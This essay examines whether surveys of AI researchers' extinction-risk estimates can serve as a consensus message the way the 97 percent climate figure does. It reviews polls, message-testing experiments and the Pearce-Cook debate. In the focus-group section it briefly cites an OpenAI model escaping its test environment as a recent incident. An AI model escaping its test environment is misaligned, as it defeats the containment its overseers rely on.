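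The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, organised a stronger statement in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than humans. They would lift it only if there were strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the political strategist Steve Bannon. By July 2026 the number of signatories had reached 71,390.

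Climate campaigners cite a consensus as evidence of danger, whereas the 2025 signatories treat the lack of a consensus on safety as a reason to wait. Disagreement among experts therefore supports the signatories' case almost as well as widespread worry would. But the statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus has to be, or among whom. People differ widely on how much agreement counts as a consensus, so the signatories may have had very different conditions in mind.

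Neither list shows what share of AI experts agrees. The University College London team found 165,226 authors of recent AI papers, and a thousand signatures from that group would be 0.6 percent of it. The other 99.4 percent might agree with the statement, disagree with it or never have heard of it. The Oregon Petition on climate change has the same flaw. The 2025 total also mixes researchers with royalty, clergy and politicians, so the growth in signatures isn't evidence that more experts agree.

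A list of signatures can show that particular people hold a view and will defend it in public. The 2023 list disproves the claim that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction. It doesn't show how worried the signatories are, since someone who put the risk at 1 percent could sign as sincerely as someone who put it at 50 percent.

Some signatories may also have had other motives. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes a common criticism that talk of extinction suits technology companies because it draws attention away from the harm their products already do. That criticism is a reason to discount the company heads' signatures, but it applies much less to academics.

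Pollsters have since asked people who hadn't volunteered to sign the 2023 statement whether they agreed with it. In a July 2023 poll, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed, as did about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Asking a random sample of AI researchers the same question would reveal much more about the profession's views than collecting more signatures.

### Both sides cite the experts

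The campaign group PauseAI wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its *Communication Strategy* advises volunteers to "defer to experts" and to "show the expert polls and surveys". It adds that the three most cited AI scientists are all warning about existential risk.

Polls and eminent individuals can give different impressions of what experts think. The UK Parliament petition *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years. The median researcher in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI gave 5 percent, in answer to a question that set no deadline and also included severe disempowerment. Of the researchers asked about the next 100 years, 41 percent gave at least 10 percent, so Hinton is far from alone. But someone who read only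 the petition couldn't know whether his estimate was typical.

A Washington Post story from April 2026, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger to the entire species", but it cites no survey.

That claim may be true if "imminent" means within a few years. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 at only 0.3 percent. But many readers will take the sentence to mean that most experts dismiss the danger altogether, and the surveys contradict that. In Field's small survey, more than three-quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An expert can also believe there is no scientific proof of a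 danger and still give it a 5 percent chance.

Campaigners now pay popular video makers to reach people who don't follow these arguments. According to the same story, all the videos on the nonprofit ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

### A consensus message about beneficial AI

The closest test of the gateway belief model on AI is *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, published in the journal *Science Communication* in February 2026. Researchers at the University of Maryland, Texas Tech University and Stony Brook University ran two preregistered experiments with messages about scientists' agreement on "socially good" AI, meaning AI that benefits society.

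The messages led people to perceive more agreement among scientists, which was linked to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. Through these beliefs and hope, the messages indirectly increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. They worked more through hope among people with high confidence in scientists' ability to work together, and more through beliefs among people with low confidence.

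As in the climate experiments, these indirect effects depend partly on correlations between people's answers. They don't by themselves show that people who read a message ended up more supportive than people who didn't.

The experiments don't test warnings of catastrophe. Their messages were good news and worked partly through hope. A warning would have to work through worry, which climate consensus messages barely changed. If the model holds for AI, messages about experts' hopes and messages about their fears could persuade people in opposite directions. Many experts have both hopes and fears, so either message alone would misrepresent their views.

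### Showing people the experts' estimates

No published experiment appears to have measured the effect of telling people what share of AI experts fear human extinction. The closest is an informal 2024 poll in which some respondents saw experts' estimates of the probability of extinction. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the poll.

Grace ran the poll with Nathan Young and called it "small and scrappy". About 570 Americans took part across four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each then read one of eleven arguments and gave a new estimate.

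AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes one based on expert opinion. The argument is that the people best placed to judge the risk include AI researchers and forecasting experts, and the median members of such groups often give extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial probability, such as 0.4 to 5 percent. The listed counterargument is that none of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

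In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimates after reading an argument, 15 percent lowered them, and the rest kept the same answer. The argument from expert opinion did worst. Grace found this interesting because people constantly use that argument in public to justify concern about existential risk.

A commenter on the post suggested that the experts' number was too low to alarm anyone. Participants' initial estimates had a median of 11 percent and a mean of 24 percent, so most of them would have had to lower their estimates to match the experts' figure. In the main climate experiments, by contrast, initial guesses averaged 67 to 85 percent, so nearly everyone who moved toward 97 percent had to move up.

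The explanation is plausible, but the poll is weak evidence for it. If the main round split people evenly, only about 45 read each argument. Even if all eleven arguments worked equally well, with 20 percent of readers moving up and 15 percent moving down, chance alone would typically leave the worst argument with about four more people moving down than up. One of the eleven was a control, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, which suggests that many of the ratings meant little.

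A message could also report the same survey as a share of experts, for instance that 47 percent of the AI researchers asked put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more. This figure might well alarm people whom the 5 percent median would reassure, but nobody seems to have compared the effects of the two.

### Extinction as a campaign message

Campaigners have more evidence on which dangers motivate people than on whether expert agreement motivates them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

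Jobs was the strongest theme, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. It came last or second to last in most groups, but ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. For jobs and children, messages that stressed the risk did better than appeals to consensus.

This method only ranks messages against each other, so the weakest theme could still motivate people and the strongest might motivate very few. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be written about a theme. A single message about a chatbot therapist lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero, meaning people chose messages as best and worst equally often.

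Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI safety, and they argue in their paper for campaigning on everyday harms. The result therefore suits their strategy. But they also take extinction risk seriously, so they had no reason to want that theme to fail.

A British experiment points the same way, though the account of it is second-hand. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a preregistered trial from March 2026 in which the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. The trial also had a campaigning purpose, as Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund,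 *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on focus groups in July and August 2026, recommends mentioning catastrophe last. The story that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to recent incidents, such as an OpenAI model escaping its test environment, and ended with future dangers.

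Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks from AI. In two of the experiments, these readers rated AI's capability to cause such harm 0.28 and 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people who read no headlines. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than concern about existential risks. The experiments show that news about extinction can change beliefs, but not whether expert agreement would, because no group read what share of experts held the view.

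### An evening at Harvard

The largest changes of mind followed a much longer event. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

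| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median range | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean, using the middle of each range | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree with the 2023 statement | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree with it | 73% | 85% |

The median makes the change look bigger than it was. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The middle ranges are 20 points wide, so a change from 59 to 61 percent would count as a 20-point increase.

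Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered them.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and half of them didn't complete both surveys. There was no control group, and people who had just heard a persuasive speaker may have felt pressure to agree. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, although anonymous polling limited what they could influence. The results are good evidence that many interested newcomers leave such an event more worried, but not that the general public would react the same way. The audience also heard an hour of arguments, so the event didn't test consensus messaging.

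### Is there a consensus gap on AI?

The public is on average less convinced about climate change than experts are, and it underestimates how much the experts agree. But the public isn't consistently more or less worried about AI than experts are.

| Estimated probability | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 35% | 62% |
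| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment: median | 11% | 5% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment: mean | 24% | 16.2% |

The first row comes from a panel survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. Both groups answered the same question, so it is good evidence that the public expects less harm of this kind than experts do. The other two rows compare the informal 2024 poll of the public with the 2023 survey of researchers. Only the public had to assume that humanity would develop very advanced AI, which could explain some of the difference.

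The public's answers about extinction also depend heavily on the response format. In the informal poll, people gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons that included "under 1 percent" than when they typed a number. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) used a slider that started at zero, which may have kept estimates down.

The public seems more pessimistic than researchers about AI as a whole. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 Americans from October 2025. About 49 percent called AI very or extremely risky for society, and 26 percent called it very or extremely beneficial. In the University College London survey, 54 percent of researchers saw more benefits than risks, and 9 percent saw more risks.

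It is harder to say whether the public's fear of losing control of AI is growing. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as steady, with around 60 percent of people concerned, and cite the Seismic Foundation among their sources. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the same foundation for a fall from 67 to 36 percent in two years. These figures can't all come from the same question. They also predate September 2026, when the debate about extinction reached millions of new people.

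None of these comparisons measures a consensus gap, because they use people's own views, not their beliefs about what experts think. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 11 percent might think the typical AI researcher puts it at 1 percent, or at 50. Eom and colleagues asked about risks, benefits, morality, research funding and chatbots' false statements, but not about experts' opinions. No published poll appears to include people's estimates of what share of AI experts fear a catastrophe or what probability the typical expert gives.

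People who have read that most experts see no imminent danger may therefore underestimate researchers' concern, while those who have mainly heard Hinton's estimate may overestimate it. Even specialists in natural language processing badly misjudged their colleagues' views on some questions, so the public's guesses are unlikely to be accurate.

People's attitudes to scientists would also affect how they responded to a correction. *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* reports lower trust in AI scientists, whose agreement a message about AI risk would cite. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 37 percent of those most inclined to accept science's authority called AI very or extremely beneficial for society, compared with 18 percent of those least inclined. The people most likely to believe a warning from scientists may therefore also be the most hopeful about AI. Party affiliation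 seems to matter much less than it does for climate change, since 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans called AI very or extremely risky.

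## Whether AI expert surveys could or should do what the 97 percent figure does

People who promote the 97 percent figure rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Nearly all the relevant experts agree on a proposition.
2. Their agreement is good evidence that the proposition is true.
3. The public underestimates the agreement.
4. Correcting the public leads to better decisions.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Experts can agree and be wrong, the public can already know what experts think, and people can learn about a consensus without changing their minds about policy. For climate change, the argument is weakest on the benefit of correcting the public, which has been small in experiments. An AI version of the argument has a problem at a much earlier step, because it is unclear whether the experts agree.

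### Two majorities from one question

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), researchers assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 percent, to five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence. Their answers for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", support several different claims.

| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Share of researchers |
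|---|---|
| At least 5% | 58% |
| Less than 5% | 42% |
| At least 10% | 38% |
| Less than 10% | 62% |

One newspaper could report that most AI researchers see at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and another that most put the chance below 10 percent. Both would be right, because about 20 percent of the researchers gave an answer from 5 percent up to just under 10 and so belong to both majorities.

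A lower threshold wouldn't necessarily produce anything like 97 percent. Grace and colleagues report that 64 percent of respondents gave a non-zero probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. The share who thought an extremely bad outcome was possible is therefore at least 64 percent, and it could be much higher, because some people may have ruled out only the extremely good outcome. But the public would learn very little from even a unanimous finding that the risk isn't zero.

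Climate figures depend on thresholds too. In Bray and von Storch's survey, the share of scientists convinced that humans are the main cause of climate change ranges from 48 to 87 percent, depending on how many points of the scale count as "convinced". But a question about the cause of warming has a natural threshold, because "mostly caused by humans" means more than half, and few climate scientists think the human share is below that.

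The probability of extinction has no such line, because how high it has to be before it matters depends on the action being considered. A 1 percent risk might justify more research but not a ban. Anyone who picks a threshold for a headline is therefore making part of that policy judgement before counting how many researchers' estimates exceed it.

AI researchers agree more about some of the things society should do. Of the 1,329 who answered a question about AI safety research, 70 percent wanted society to prioritize it more. In the University College London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that two thirds of researchers thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images.

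The 70 percent figure is the best candidate for a consensus message. People in the experiment on genetically modified food required, on average, 62 percent agreement for a consensus. The 70 percent figure is above that level, while the 58 percent who see at least a 5 percent risk fall just short.

Grace's team defined AI safety research broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at minimising risks, so a researcher worried about fake news and one worried about extinction could both want more of it. Their agreement on wanting more research doesn't show that they agree on the danger. AI researchers may also benefit from new funding for AI research. Finally, the question compared the ideal level of priority with the level in 2023, which has since changed.

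Grace and colleagues write that some of the biggest areas of consensus concerned "how wide-open possibilities for the future appear to be". The survey asked about 11 traits that AI systems might have in 2043, such as taking actions to gain power. No more than 55 percent of respondents agreed that any one trait was very likely, or agreed that any one was very unlikely. That could mean that individual researchers are unsure, or that confident researchers disagree. Many seem to be unsure, since 64 percent thought both extreme outcomes were possible.

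### When agreement is evidence

Researchers can agree because they share a bias or are fighting a common enemy, as the philosopher Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, points out. Miller argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and gives three conditions for this:

- **Social calibration:** the researchers mean the same things by their terms and judge evidence by the same standards.
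- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion.
- **Social diversity:** the people who agree come from varied backgrounds, which makes a shared bias a less likely explanation.

The consensus on human-caused warming does well on the first two. Climate scientists share measurements and methods, and they can disagree about how models handle clouds while agreeing on what would count as a good model. The independent records of warming that Oreskes cites, from thermometers to tree rings, are a clear case of consilience. Diversity is harder to establish from the surveys, because some reached mostly Americans. But climate research is international, and its conclusions have survived attacks from well-funded opponents.

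Estimates of extinction risk from AI do worst on calibration. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that there are no established methods for making such judgements well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, participants who understood each other's arguments still reasoned from different starting points and had no shared standard for choosing between those starting points.

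Consilience is also weak. Grace and colleagues list the median dates from several formal models of when AI will transform the world or match human abilities. One model, which compares AI systems with biological brains, gives 2052. Another, based on how many new insights the field still needs, gives a date after 3000. The evidence for global warming is convincing partly because independent records, such as tree rings and thermometers, agree much more closely than these models do.

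The AI survey does better on diversity, because academics and people in industry gave similar answers and seniority made little difference. That makes it less likely that one group produced the median. But diversity makes an agreement more credible only if there is one, and individual answers ranged from near zero to well over 50 percent.

How independently people reached their views matters more than how many of them agree, a point associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Suppose ten experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time, and all ten answer yes to a particular question. If they make their mistakes independently, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds that they are right are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only 7 to 3.

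Climate scientists aren't fully independent, since they read the same journals and know what their colleagues think, but their instruments are much more independent. A thermometer in Siberia and an ice core from Greenland don't influence each other, so agreement between them is strong evidence even if the people studying them talk every day.

AI researchers who have never studied extinction risk may take their estimates from the same few books, open letters and earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many inaccurate predictions can still be fairly accurate, but averaging only cancels errors that differ from one another, not errors that respondents share. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, so pooling their forecasts would not have fixed the error.

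These points do not apply to every question about AI. Researchers can test whether an existing model helps people write malicious software, repeat the test in another laboratory and argue about the result using shared standards. Agreement on such a result could meet Miller's conditions in much the same way as agreement on the cause of warming.

### Who the experts are, and what they stand to gain

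The people who study the cause of warming are an obvious group to ask about it. But a forecast of extinction from AI depends on what companies will build, how the systems will behave, and whether governments and other institutions could stop a disaster, and no profession covers all three.

Estimates of AI risk depend on which group is surveyed. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters, 2 percent among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 3 percent among AI experts, and 4.75 percent among people who studied existential risk generally. Surveys of climate scientists also vary by specialty, but how closely respondents work on the question can explain most of the differences. For AI risk, people disagree about which group works most closely on the question.

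O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports an idea from the sociology of technology, that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. Their evidence is that researchers had a wide range of worries. But a group can have varied worries even if each member is quite certain, so the survey doesn't really test the idea. If the idea is right, it is a reason to be careful with confident forecasts from people who comment on AI without building or studying it.

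Many experts also have money at stake. A company researcher whose salary depends on selling AI has a reason to play down its dangers. In the London survey, researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks. But the same researcher might also gain from exaggerating what the technology can do, and warning that it could end the world makes it seem powerful. Safety researchers often depend on donors who consider the risk serious, so they have a reason not to conclude that it is negligible.

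It makes more sense to ask which answer a person's stake favors than to ignore everyone with a stake, which would exclude most of the people who know the technology. A warning that machine learning could cause human extinction is more persuasive from a researcher in the field with no connection to AI safety than from someone whose job is to prevent extinction. For the same reason, a reassurance from a company that sells AI should count for little by itself.

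Climate scientists have faced similar accusations, usually that they exaggerate warming to win grants. Their motives matter less because others can check the temperature record. People can check much less of a forecast for 2100, so they have to rely more on the forecaster, whose motives then matter more.

### What disagreement can show

Someone who wants to warn the public about AI may not need a consensus. To refute a politician who says that experts have dismissed the danger, they only need to show that many experts haven't. The 38 percent of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance are easily enough, even if the sample was somewhat biased.

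Suppose a reader is unsure whether to trust experts who put the risk at 0.1 percent or experts who put it at 10 percent, but thinks the sceptics are three times as likely to be right. The reader's own estimate should be 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 10, or about 2.6 percent. This is much closer to the sceptics' estimate than to the other, but still 26 times as high. To dismiss the risk, the reader would have to be nearly certain that the worried experts are wrong.

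This reasoning is sound if the worried experts know something relevant. If nobody has any insight into the question, their estimates aren't evidence about the risk, and the reader has to judge the arguments directly. The surveys would still refute the claim that experts agree AI is safe, but they wouldn't show that AI is dangerous. They also refute the claim that experts agree AI will probably destroy humanity, since 62 percent of the researchers put the probability of an extremely bad outcome below 10 percent.

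Uncertainty doesn't automatically favour caution either. Luntz advised Republicans to stress scientific uncertainty as a reason not to act on climate change, while campaigners who want to slow AI down cite uncertainty as a reason to act. Whether uncertainty justifies action depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and who should have to prove their case, and a survey of experts can't settle either question.

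### What the public would have to be wrong about

The consensus gap on climate change was large and well documented when communicators began trying to close it. The *Consensus Handbook*, a guide to communicating the climate consensus, reports that the public on average estimates scientific agreement at about 67 percent, and that only 13 percent of Americans know it is above 90 percent. Many science teachers don't know this either, and present contrarian views alongside the mainstream ones.

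Nobody has published comparable figures for AI. To collect them, pollsters would first have to decide which answer to count as correct. They could ask people to guess what share of AI researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, but the correct answer would range from 38 to 51 percent depending on which of Grace's questions they used. A guess of 45 percent could be too high for one question and too low for another.

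Existing comparisons suggest that the public and researchers differ more about AI's benefits than about its dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as ways AI could harm people's lives. But 36 percent of the public thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1 percent of researchers.

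These are people's own opinions, not their beliefs about what researchers think, but they suggest that an honest effort to bring the public closer to researchers' views could make people more positive about AI overall. A campaigner who reports expert opinion in order to increase alarm might not succeed.

### The argument against counting climate consensus

Even if the public did misjudge AI experts' views, it would still be unclear whether correcting people would improve their decisions. Climate researchers had this argument in 2017, when the sociologist Warren Pearce and five colleagues published *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus*. They accepted that humans are warming the planet, but objected to counting and publicising the consensus because, they argued, repeating such a minimal claim distracts people from harder questions about values and policy.

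They argued that counting had also failed to settle anything. Cook's 2013 study was meant to remove doubt but set off years of dispute about abstracts that took no position. Studies of other political controversies suggest that this is normal. When a lot depends on a number, each side has a reason to look for flaws in the other's methods, and scientific work always involves judgement calls that can be disputed.

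The consensus on the cause of warming doesn't extend to everything that matters for policy. In 2013 the IPCC declined to give a best estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, because different lines of evidence gave different values. Pearce and colleagues called it self-defeating to rely on consensus to shut down public debate, because climate science is complex and its findings often conflict.

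Their main historical example is the hole in the ozone layer. Before the negotiations that led to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, expectations of a strong treaty were low despite claims that scientists agreed about long-term ozone loss. Then researchers discovered the hole over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Large chemical companies and the European Community also changed their positions. Pearce and colleagues credit those events with the treaty and think scientific agreement had little to do with it.

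They add that governments can make progress without accepting the consensus. Texas became the leading producer of wind power in the United States during the 14 years that Rick Perry, who rejected the consensus, was governor.

Cook replied, and summarised the reply in *Why the 97% climate consensus is important*, written with van der Linden and two other researchers. They called the choice between communicating the consensus and discussing policy a "false choice", since people who accept that a problem exists can discuss solutions more easily. Opponents of climate policy had spent decades attacking the consensus, and one analysis of conservative opinion articles found that their most common claim was that it didn't exist. Dropping the subject would leave that claim unanswered. Cook and his colleagues also argued that it is unethical to withhold such information when the planet's future is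 at stake.

*A Reply to Cook and Oreskes on Climate Science Consensus Messaging* (Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues, 2017) quotes Oreskes's separate reply as saying that "no consensus" is still "a contrarian talking point". According to the paper, Cook and Oreskes also both relied on market research by fossil fuel companies, which had found that doubt about the science was useful for fighting regulation. Pearce and colleagues thought it odd for scholars to trust corporate research over academic studies of how policy is made.

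They answered with polls from 2017, in which only 13 percent of Americans knew that agreement among climate scientists was above 90 percent. Yet 70 percent thought global warming was happening, 58 percent thought humans were mostly causing it, and 69 percent of registered voters wanted the United States to take part in the Paris climate agreement.

These figures show that people can support action without knowing the exact level of agreement, but not that knowing it makes no difference. Many of those people may have believed that most scientists agreed, which is close enough to the truth to have influenced them. And if only 58 percent thought humans were the main cause, a large minority was still unconvinced.

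The ozone example has similar limits. It shows that a scientific consensus may not be enough to produce a treaty, and that a shocking discovery can do more. But scientists made that discovery, and governments might have reacted differently if scientists had been telling them that ozone loss was a myth.

Later experiments partly supported both sides. Consensus messages slightly strengthen belief in human-caused warming, as Cook and colleagues said, but they have little or no effect on support for action, which fits the opposing argument that policy depends on other things. Neither side measured whether publicity for the 97 percent figure crowds out discussion of policy. Pearce and colleagues agreed that the consensus is sometimes worth stating, so by the end much of the dispute was about how often to state it.

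Pearce and colleagues wanted communicators to begin with policy choices instead. They described My2050, a British government website where people designed their own plan for meeting the country's 2050 carbon target and saw what each choice required. In separate workshops, some participants who doubted climate change were still enthusiastic about moving away from fossil fuels.

### The same arguments applied to AI

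Most of the case against counting is stronger for AI. The 97 percent figure summarises a conclusion that rests on measurements. A median of 5 percent looks just as exact, but it summarises rough guesses, which can shift considerably with the wording of the question. Reporting only the median also hides dissent in both directions, from researchers who think the risk is negligible and from those who think disaster is likely.

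ESPAI has already drawn disputes like those that followed Cook's study. Critics have attacked its response rate, funding and wording, and Grace has answered them at length. If governments began to base policy on its numbers, people on both sides would have more reason to attack them. Views of AI risk don't yet differ much between American political parties, and a public fight over whose experts to believe could change that.

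How people interpret percentages is also a problem. Landrum and Slater point out that a message about 97 percent draws attention to the other 3 percent, whom opponents can present as modern Galileos. A message about AI would draw attention to a much larger group. They describe a study by Chinn and colleagues in which people told that 25 or 45 percent of scientists agreed gave lower estimates of certainty than people told nothing about agreement. "Thirty-eight percent of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent risk" sounds alarming to someone who had assumed that nobody did, but others may take it to mean that most experts aren't worried.

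Cook's side of the argument also applies to AI, but the moral case for publicising the climate consensus depends on that consensus being real. When experts disagree, honesty requires reporting the disagreement. If survey researchers stay silent because their numbers are imprecise, people will learn about expert opinion from open letters, company executives and scientists on television, and will probably get a worse picture than a rough survey could give them.

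The ozone case also suggests that a serious accident could influence AI policy more than any figure for expert agreement. But governments would still have to decide how to respond, and they would do that better if they already knew which measures experts broadly supported.

### Better questions and fuller answers

Researchers can measure expert opinion more carefully by asking about a single, narrow statement. The philosopher Peter Vickers and colleagues have developed large polls that do this with many scientists at once. A single question takes little time to answer, which should make it easier to reach people who ignore long surveys. Everyone also sees the same words, and researchers can repeat the poll to see whether opinion has changed.

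For AI, the statement might be that current methods can't reliably control a system much more capable than humans. That would avoid asking respondents for a probability they have never thought about. The problem of thresholds would remain, because people can interpret "reliably" and "much more capable" differently, and a campaigner could choose whichever wording gets the most agreement. Teams with opposing views could reduce that risk by writing the statement together.

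Asking a broad range of scientists also has a drawback, since the climate surveys found less agreement among scientists in general than among specialists. A broad poll on AI would need to report specialists' answers separately, which requires defining who counts as a specialist.

An easier improvement would be to report the whole spread of answers. ESPAI's main result could be that out of every 100 researchers, 42 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, 20 put it at 5 percent or more but below 10, and 38 put it at 10 percent or more. This is hardly longer than a sentence about the median, and nobody could use it to claim that researchers agree.

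Grace and colleagues also published a chart of 800 individual answers, with a bar for each person divided into their probabilities for the five outcomes. It shows that many researchers who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones, which no single percentage can show. But readers can pick out the part of the range they already believe. Researchers could test how much this happens by showing people the median, the share above a threshold, or the full spread, then asking them what AI experts think.

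Landrum and Slater suggest describing how scientists reached a conclusion instead of how many accept it. Communicators might say who sat on an expert panel, what evidence the panel reviewed, and who checked its report. This gives people a reason to trust the conclusion, but it only works if a panel has reached one.

### Building a consensus at a conference

All of these methods measure opinions that researchers already have. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, should go further and help researchers reach agreement. Bommasani, who works at Stanford University, separates producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus from it. Conferences and journals already produce the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts with the backing of 30 countries, summarises it. In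 Bommasani's view, nobody was forming a consensus from it.

NeurIPS has the advantages of size, breadth and researchers' respect, with more than 16,000 people from many branches of AI attending in 2024. Government summits on AI attract more attention but change with politics. The paper predates the United Nations scientific panel on AI, which is modelled partly on the IPCC and may eventually do some of the same work.

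Bommasani's model is the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and the panel selects authors to balance regions and disciplines. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through discussion rather than voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to ranges of probability. Governments then review the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

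NeurIPS would start with three cheap trials: a standing group to work on policy questions year-round, a special category of papers to reward attempts to resolve disagreements, and debates with audience surveys before and after. The surveys would be useful even if the rest failed, because they would show whether hearing the other side changes researchers' minds.

The proposed topics are much narrower than extinction. One is which tests of AI models are good enough for regulators to rely on. Another is how to decide which models a law should cover, for example by the amount of computing used to train them. Researchers disagree about whether that amount is a good measure of risk, but they have evidence on the question and could collect more.

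Bommasani expects people to object that AI researchers are too divided, and replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before the IPCC's work brought them together. The comparison leaves out how much new evidence climate scientists obtained in the meantime. In the forecasting tournament and the Delphi study, discussion alone did little to resolve disagreement about the probability of catastrophe, though the Delphi experts mostly agreed on who was responsible for preventing harm. If discussions at NeurIPS followed the same pattern, researchers would move closer to agreement on tests and regulations but not on the chance of extinction.

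NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, and company researchers make up much of its audience and leadership. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this with rules like those it uses for conflicts of interest in peer review. That may work for a technical question about a test, but it would be much harder to persuade the public that a conference funded by AI companies was impartial about whether those companies were endangering everyone.

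An official statement can also hide how many members disagree with it. Oreskes records that in 2003 the American Meteorological Society declared that "human activities are contributing to climate change". When researchers surveyed its members about eight years later, only 73 percent thought so. A statement on AI risk from NeurIPS would therefore need to be accompanied by a published survey showing how many members agree.

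Bommasani acknowledges a more serious risk, which is that panels looking for agreement tend to concentrate on the most likely outcomes, where they can find it, and may omit or play down extreme possibilities. Critics have faulted the IPCC for this. AI experts disagree most about extreme outcomes, so a consensus report could omit extinction entirely, and readers might assume that experts had considered the danger and dismissed it.
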